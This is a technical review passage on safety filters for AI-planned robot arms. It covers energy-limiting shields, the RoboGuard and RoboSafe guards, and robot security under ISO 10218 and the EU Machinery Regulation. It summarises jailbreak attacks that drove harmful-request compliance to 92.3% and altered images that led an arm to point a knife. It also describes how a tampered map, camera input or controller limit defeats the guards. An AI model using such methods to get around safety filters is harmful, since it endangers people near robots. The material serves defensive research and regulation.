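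The proof works by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if it will still have a verified way to stop afterwards, so it always has one. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner chose the target, but it assumes that sensors locate the person within a known error and that the arm follows its path exactly. A person can still walk into the stopped arm, as happened in about 10% of the simulated episodes.

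In a simulation with random targets, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision with the person in about 20% of episodes and the shielded arm had none. Both reached the target about 65% of the time. When the person blocked the direct route, the shielded arm learned to go around them, while the unshielded arm kept colliding and never learned to reach the target, probably because each collision ended the episode and cut the learning short.

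An arm that stops whenever contact is possible has little time to work at a shared bench. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows contact but limits the arm's kinetic energy at contact. Its SARA shield first checks whether the arm could trap a part of the person's body. It rules out trapping against a table, for example, if the gap between arm and table is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the table. It then applies an energy limit that depends on the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the tool.

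A blunt blow may transfer at most 0.49 J to a hand and 0.11 J to a face, according to a draft of the new ISO 10218. A sharp edge may transfer at most 0.02 J to a trapped hand. For the example arm, which has a reflected mass of 4 kg, these limits correspond to maximum speeds of about 0.5, 0.23 and 0.1 m/s. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) describes an earlier contact mode that slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before it touched anyone.

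To test how much safety rules reduce a robot arm's performance, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tabletop tasks and simulated an arm working alongside their movements under different rules.

| Rule | Share of the unprotected arm's progress |
|---|---|
| Stop when anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 7% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 39% |
| Stop only when contact is possible | 59% |
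| Limit energy, treating all contact as clamping | 82% |
| Limit energy by type of contact | 93% |

On a real arm, the full shield kept 94% of the progress. The arm followed a preset pick-and-place path in all these trials, so the loss of about 7% may not hold for a learned planner, whose movements vary more.

The team also pressed the arm against a device that imitates trapped body parts. They tested four tool shapes and five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. They entered the person's position by hand for these tests, so the results support the energy calculation but not the tracking of people. The other trials tracked people with a motion-capture system, which few workshops have, although the method can also use laser scanners or depth cameras.

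Besides good tracking, the proof assumes that no part of the body approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, that the person doesn't make the blow worse by moving into the arm, and that the shield has a map of everything that could trap someone. A person who trips towards the arm may break the first two assumptions, and a trolley parked beside the bench breaks the third.

SARA would slow a straightening arm more effectively than a cap on hand speed, because its energy calculation includes the elbow's fast sideways movement. But SARA limits only the first impact. After a contact within the 0.11 J limit for the face, the motors could still supply the 2.2 J that breaks a clamped jaw. Thumm and colleagues rely on a separate reaction to prevent this, which in their tests used a force sensor at the hand and responded within 0.1 s.

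A single energy limit can also be misleading when used in place of a force limit, because the energy that produces a given force depends on what the arm hits. *ContactRL* (2025) describes a filter that caps the kinetic energy of an arm controlled by a learned policy to keep contact force below 50 N. With the ISO stiffness values, the energy that produces 50 N is about 0.05 J for a chest but only 0.017 J for a hand.

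*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) checks the movements of a deployed factory robot against SARA's limits and finds a peak energy of 0.295 J in the zone where the robot slows down for people. That is safe for a hand but 2.7 times the limit for a face. The analysis left out contact with the head. To cover it, the robot would have had to slow to about 43% of its normal speed instead of 70%. Whether the omission is reasonable depends on whether workers ever lean in toward the robot.

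### Guards that reason about meaning

None of these calculations can detect whether the task itself is dangerous. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which addresses this by turning written rules into constraints on a plan. A designer writes general rules once, such as not to harm anyone physically. A language model then uses these rules and the robot's current map of places and objects to write specific constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "never" and "until". If a person is standing in region 3, for example, the constraint might be "never go to region 3".

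An ordinary algorithm then checks the plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks one, the algorithm substitutes a plan that satisfies them all. The language model that writes the constraints never receives the user's instructions, so that model is much harder for a malicious user to manipulate.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested 70 harmful requests in three types of simulated environments. When they made the requests directly, the unguarded planner followed 1.3% of them. Under the most effective attack, that rose to 92.3%, and RoboGuard cut it to 2.3%. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded in 5.2% of attempts. All the harmless tasks still worked with RoboGuard running.

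RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful behaviours in physical tests on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled mobile robot. These results concern where a robot drives and what it looks for, so they don't show that the method can control how fast an arm swings. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that temporal logic may be unsuitable when safety depends on the dynamics of the motion.

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a guard for a robot arm. Before each action, a vision-language model examines the camera image and retrieves similar cases from a memory of safe and risky actions. It then writes short conditions, such as whether the robot is holding a knife, and ordinary code evaluates them. If the result indicates danger, the guard blocks the action. Other conditions cover sequences, such as turning off a stove within two steps of turning it on. If a required step is missing, the guard can insert it.

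In a household simulator, averaged over three planners, RoboSafe had the best balance between blocking danger and allowing ordinary work:

| Guard | Dangerous tasks carried out | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec, fixed rules written by people | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe, a model that judges each action | 8% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 5% | 89% |

ThinkSafe prevents harm nearly as well, but it blocks so much ordinary work that users would probably switch it off. RoboSafe was much weaker on long tasks where the danger comes from the order or timing of steps. It raised the share of safe plans on those tasks from 10% to 37%, so most plans still broke a safety condition or failed for another reason.

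The hardware test used a myCobot 280, a small six-jointed arm controlled by GPT-4o. In one task the arm was supposed to pick up a knife and swing it wildly, and in the other it was supposed to drop a wooden cube on a figure lying down. In both tasks, the guard stopped the arm after it had picked up the object. *RoboSafe* doesn't report the number of runs, so this demonstration can't support a success rate. The stopped arm was still holding the knife, which could cut someone who reached across the bench.

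The reported delay is about 0.02 s per action. That seems too short for a vision-language model to process an image and write conditions, so the figure probably covers only running the finished check. A slow check does little harm if the arm waits for it. But a person can step into the path of an action that the guard has already approved, and a geometric filter then has to prevent a collision.

### What a filter needs to hold against any plan

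The induction proof for the learned arm and the theorem behind RoboGuard both show that the resulting movement or plan satisfies the safety condition, whatever plan goes in. This is very attractive when a planner may be misdirected, because nobody has to predict how it will go wrong. The logic is sound, but it applies to the filter's model of the scene, so people can still be hurt if that model doesn't match the real scene.

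With α set to 2 in the barrier condition, the filter permits 0.4 m/s at contact if the tracking system places a person 20 cm too far away. A 20 cm blade missing from the arm model has the same effect. If the position data is 0.1 s old, someone walking toward the arm at 1.6 m/s is 16 cm closer than the filter calculates. Together the three errors total 56 cm, and the filter then permits 1.1 m/s at contact. Thumm and colleagues add margins for measurement error and delay. Their guarantee holds as long as the real errors stay within those margins, but no reasonable margin covers a person the sensors miss completely.

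The filter also needs inputs that the planner, or whoever has misdirected it, cannot alter. If the filter and the planner use the same wrong conversion from camera to robot coordinates, the filter can get the person's position wrong just as the planner gets the screwdriver's position wrong. RoboSafe's guard works from the same observations as the planner, so altered camera images like those in the ANNIE experiments might mislead both. In RoboSafe's tests against attacks, only the instructions were manipulated, and the guard held dangerous tasks to about 5%.

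The strongest attackers tested against RoboGuard could see the robot's map and the guard's constraints, but they could not edit the map, which would have given them much more power. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures. The operator in the X-Safe test likewise controlled only the arm's target. If the operator could have deleted an obstacle from the simulated copy, the filter would have let the arm hit it.

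All of these filters are research software. Thumm and colleagues describe their shield as certifiable, but nobody has yet certified it as a safety-rated function. A workshop that installs any of these filters still needs the robot maker's limits as a backup.

### Separate guards or safer models

Kim and colleagues argue that robots with AI planners need modular guards, which are separate components outside the planner that it can't bypass. Each guard handles a different type of failure. They summarise the opposing view as the belief that safety belongs inside the model. Developers can train a model on human feedback and written principles, or include safety from the start of training, so that it behaves safely without an external check. This could in principle cover hazards that nobody thought to write a rule for.

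Kim and colleagues object that training provides no safeguard when the planner fails. They also point out that real-world data rarely contains catastrophic failures, so a model has few examples of the cases that matter most. The RoboGuard experiments support them, since the unguarded planner's training stopped almost every direct request but failed against 92.3% of attacks. Thumm and Althoff also tried penalising collisions heavily during training, without success, but their small simulated planner from 2022 is weak evidence about current models.

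Guards also have drawbacks. A filter that changes actions takes the arm into situations its planner was not trained on, which helps explain the deadlocks in X-Safe. RoboGuard used GPT-4o for both the planner and the guard, so the two may make the same mistakes. Some of the guard's failures occurred because it did not treat a hammer as a possible weapon.

Kim and colleagues propose combining their decision gate with a second gate for motor commands, but their position paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the two work together. A robot with several checks could also complete fewer tasks. X-Safe kept about 91% of its simulated planner's successes, and RoboSafe kept about 92%. If those shares multiplied, a robot with both would keep about 84%.

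The case for a separate barrier seems stronger, at least for an arm that can injure someone in a fraction of a second, but it doesn't rule out safety training. Beaudin and colleagues suggest training the planner with the filter already in place, and the arm that learned to go around a person was trained with its shield active. The example arm's planner could be trained the same way, with the 80 cm boundary active, and would then be less likely to propose moves that cross it.

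## Security of the safety limits and the EU Machinery Regulation

An 80 cm limit on the example arm's reach protects nobody if the person who misdirects the planner can also raise the limit to 1.1 m. Other protections may depend on that limit too. Suppose a floor scanner stops the arm when someone comes within 1.6 m of the base, which is far enough only while the hand stays within 80 cm. If an attacker removes the reach limit, the scanner still works correctly, but a person walking towards the fully extended arm covers 0.64 m while it reacts and stops. They end up 0.96 m from the base, so they come within the arm's 1.1 m reach before it has stopped.

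### The 2017 findings

Security studies in 2017 found that attackers could remotely change safety-relevant settings on the controllers of industrial and collaborative robots. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) showed that an attacker could violate three requirements: precise sensing, correct execution of the control logic and safety for human operators.

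Trend Micro's *Rogue Robots* lists altered controller parameters first among its attacks. It also reports outdated software, default passwords that users could not change, and tens of thousands of industrial devices with public internet addresses, though it does not establish how many of those devices were robots.

According to Trend Micro, the manufacturers took the results responsibly and showed a positive attitude towards securing their robots, but this statement does not describe any repairs. The findings are also nine years old, so they are poor evidence about a controller on sale today.

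The 2017 team studied the robot controller. *Rogue Automation*, a later work by two of its members, Maggi and Pogliani, covers vulnerable and malicious code in the industrial programs that run on such controllers. Checking for such code is harder with an AI planner, because the planner's commands change with every request.

### Keeping the limits out of the planner's reach

The usual defence is to keep the limits in a separate safety controller, which reads the joint sensors itself and can stop the motors whatever the planner does. The planner can request movements but has no command for changing a limit.

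With this separation, an attacker needs two break-ins instead of one. In an invented example, an attacker controls the planner on 1 day in 1,000 and the safety settings on 1 day in 10,000. If the two events are independent, the attacker controls both on 1 day in 10 million. But if half of the planner break-ins also expose the safety password, because someone saved it on the same computer, the attacker controls both on 1 day in 2,000, which is 5,000 times as often.

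A changed limit also stays changed until someone notices. If operators compare the loaded settings with the approved ones only every 100 days, a change lasts 50 days on average. In the independent case, the coincidence then becomes roughly 50 times as likely as with a check every morning. On the UR7e, operators can check the settings with the safety checksum. They need to keep the approved checksum separately, such as on paper, because an attacker who can change the settings may also be able to change a copy stored with them.

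A four-character code with 16 possible values per character has 65,536 combinations, which is plenty for detecting a typing error. To protect against deliberate forgery, a manufacturer needs something stronger, such as a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

Changes to the limits should need authorisation and leave a record. A password gives little protection if the whole workshop knows it. A key switch on the robot protects better against a remote attacker, because someone has to be there to turn it. Neither stops an authorised person from loosening a limit to get rid of nuisance stops. A log can at least show who changed the limit and when, provided that person can't edit the log.

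The failure rates that manufacturers state for safety functions don't include tampering. If someone tampered with the limits once in ten years of continuous operation, the tampering rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 60 times the failure rate that Universal Robots gives for a safety function.

The emergency stop has to bypass the planner too. A button wired to the safety controller still works when the planner has crashed or is under an attacker's control. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery sold in the EU, requires the emergency stop to work at all times and in every operating mode. Releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one.

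The Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, which is realistic because a fast extension can reach a bystander before anyone presses a button. The button is more useful when an arm keeps pressing on someone or swings back and hits them again. The Regulation also requires the stop to create no additional risk and, where necessary, to trigger or permit "safeguard movements". If an arm has pinned someone to a wall, this movement could be a short retreat, which the UR7e's emergency stop doesn't make.

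Even a perfectly secure 80 cm limit wouldn't stop an attacker from sending a knife anywhere within 80 cm of the base.

### Cybersecurity in ISO 10218:2025

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but Part 1 covers cybersecurity only "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety". It therefore covers an attack that raises a speed limit, but not the theft of a customer's product designs from the controller. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) describes the same restriction.

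Part 1 has two clauses on cybersecurity, one about the robot's design and one about the instruction handbook. Each takes up less than a page of the 95-page document, so neither can be very detailed. Other clauses cover communications and how people set the parameters of safety functions. Judging by their titles, none of the other standards that Part 1 makes binding is specifically about cybersecurity. Manufacturers probably have considerable freedom in how they protect the limits, so a buyer should ask what a particular maker has done.

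The new edition also gives manufacturers more settings to protect. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) writes that Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and that every manufacturer has gaps to close. She works for Universal Robots and led the ISO working group, so she knows the standard well but also has a stake in it. She expected ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition in spring 2027.

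Nelson Shea also warns that many users assemble their own robot cells without realising that Part 2 applies to them. A workshop that buys an arm and connects an AI planner to it is doing an integrator's work, which includes securing that connection.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires against tampering

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, whereas the Regulation is law throughout the EU. It has a requirement called "protection against corruption", meaning corruption of software, data and signals. Under it, the manufacturer must:

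- design the machine so that connecting another device, directly or remotely, doesn't lead to a hazardous situation;
- identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption;
- enable the machine to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely;
- make the machine collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

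A planner running on a separate computer is "another device", so the first item, read literally, makes the robot's maker responsible for anything the planner might command. The Regulation relaxes this for an arm sold on its own, which counts as partly completed machinery, because some requirements can be met only once the arm is part of a complete machine.

The control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the risks. Researchers have published attacks on planners, including the altered images that made a real arm point a knife at someone, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

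The EU Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This prohibits a planner from learning to widen its own 80 cm boundary because it completes more tasks that way. It should also prohibit an operator from loosening a limit after too many nuisance stops, if the looser limit is dangerous.

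The Regulation requires that a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software remain available for five years. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. Both records are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so these clauses don't entitle an injured worker to see them. The clauses also don't require a copy of the camera images and commands that passed through the planner, so an investigator could establish that nobody had changed the limits and still not know why the arm extended.

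### The movement space of a fully extended arm

The clause that most closely fits an unwanted extension covers control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space".

The clause specifies no distance. If the manufacturer of the example machine has defined the space as everything within 80 cm of the base, an arm that reaches 1.1 m violates the clause, even in an empty room. If the manufacturer has defined it as everything within 1.1 m, the clause permits full extension. The manufacturer would still have to justify the larger space, because the Regulation's general principles require manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise minimise the risks. "Task" can be defined just as broadly. A company selling a general-purpose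 planner has an incentive to define the task as "fetching and handling objects", which would include handing someone a knife.

The manufacturer defines the space. The manufacturer is whoever builds the complete machine for a specific application, which can be the integrator or a workshop building for its own use rather than the company whose name is on the arm. Someone who adds a planner to an older arm could also become the manufacturer. Politis' *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα*, citing Cyprus's labour inspectorate, reports that anyone who makes a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer and has to repeat the conformity process. Under the Regulation's definition, a software change can qualify if the original maker didn't plan for it and it increases the risk enough to require new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system.

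It is less clear whether an AI planner is "self-evolving", a term that the Regulation's main list of definitions doesn't include. A vision-language-action model whose developers froze it before sale doesn't evolve during use, although it produces movements that nobody programmed. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes machinery that must stay within defined limits while its learning system adapts during operation. On that reading, the clause might not apply to a frozen model. The Regulation would still apply, because it also prohibits hazardous situations caused by errors in the logic of any control system, so a cautious manufacturer would define a movement space anyway.

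For the example arm, convincing evidence of compliance would combine several things:

| Evidence | What it would establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment with a drawing of the permitted space | Why the manufacturer chose 80 cm | The chosen space may be too generous |
| Safety settings and their checksum | The arm is running the approved limit | The approved settings may omit a long tool |
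| Tests that command the arm past the boundary at top speed with its heaviest load | How far the hand actually gets | Other postures may give worse results |
| Log of interventions | Whether anyone changed the limit after the tests | A person with enough access may have edited the log |

The boundary tests matter because the clause concerns what the machine does, not what the planner requests. When the hand of the simplified arm, which has two 0.55 m links, passes 80 cm, the elbow is still bent 87 degrees from straight and may be turning at 120 degrees a second. If the safety controller takes 0.1 s to respond to the crossing and then brakes the elbow evenly over 0.2 s, the elbow turns a further 24 degrees and the hand reaches 94 cm. To keep the hand within 80 cm, the controller would have to intervene at 63 cm or, to leave more of the bench usable, slow the arm as it approaches the boundary.

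Testing the boundary itself gives much stronger evidence than running the planner many times without a violation, because the test doesn't depend on what the planner happens to request. After 1,000 runs without a violation, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which would mean one or two violations a day at 500 runs a day.

Separating the limits from the planner also affects who checks the machine. Gowling WLG explains that machinery using machine learning for safety functions needs certification by an independent body. Ordinary robot arms are not on the Regulation's lists of higher-risk machinery, so a workshop whose arm relies on conventional safety functions may be able to assess its own compliance. It would probably need outside certification if the arm used a machine-learning vision system to decide when to slow down for people.

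### The application date and the 2026 omnibus

The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. IBF Solutions notes that the version published in June 2023 had errors in its dates, which a correction fixed that July. Politis gives 14 January, possibly taken from the uncorrected version. EU countries must continue to allow the sale of arms that reached the market lawfully under the old Directive, so many workshops will use arms that never had to meet the movement-space clause.

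The EU's 2026 omnibus on AI did not change the application date, but it changed which law governs AI in machinery. Under the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

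Industry welcomed the change. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's statement *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that avoiding a second conformity assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the result a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to detect a colleague and leaves no record of why.

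That criticism is partly right, because the Regulation doesn't yet have the AI Act's rules on training data or quality management. But its movement-space clause will apply from January 2027, and its one-year record of safety decisions addresses the forklift example if the system counts as self-evolving and an authority asks for the data. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. Moving machinery out of those rules therefore creates an additional gap only if the Commission misses its deadline or writes weaker requirements.

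The new requirements may not cover the example arm's planner. Under the omnibus, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, which seems to describe a planner that can drive an arm into someone. However, such a system is high-risk only if the product also needs a third-party assessment, and an ordinary arm may not need one.

A separate package, the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026), would also amend the Regulation, but it concerns digital documents and technical specifications. FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, an industry statement, objects that machinery makers would have to issue electronic declarations from January 2027, without the two-year transition proposed for other industries. That dispute doesn't affect how far an arm may reach.

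### Humanoid and service robots

The Regulation covers many robots that ISO 10218 excludes, because it protects consumers as well as professional users. A humanoid that carries trays in a hotel is not exempt just because the public can approach it. The Regulation excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, but it isn't clear whether a domestic robot with a 1.1 m arm counts as one. Machines specially designed for research and temporary laboratory use are also exempt. A company may show a non-compliant robot at trade fairs and demonstrations if a visible sign says that it doesn't comply, but the company must take adequate measures to protect people.

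Technical standards for these robots are less settled than those for factory arms. ISO published ISO 13482, a standard for personal care robots, in 2014, before anyone connected language models to robot arms. In 2025 its robotics committee was working on ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively, such as legged humanoids.

Balance makes the emergency stop much harder to design. Cutting the motor power to a fixed arm lets the brakes hold it, but a standing humanoid may fall over. Treat the Booster T1, the 30 kg, 1.18 m robot that approached seated volunteers, as a uniform rod that topples from upright. The energy released by the time it lies flat is

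$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m g h = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 30 \times 9.81 \times 1.18 \approx 174 \text{ J}$$

which is 16 times the example arm's 10.6 J at full speed. The top of the rod lands at $\sqrt{3gh}$, or about 5.9 m/s. A stop that stays within the Regulation's ban on additional risk would probably have to keep the legs powered while it halts the arms, or lower the robot to the ground in a controlled way. The safety controller would then have to keep the robot balanced without relying on the planner, a much more complicated job than applying a brake.
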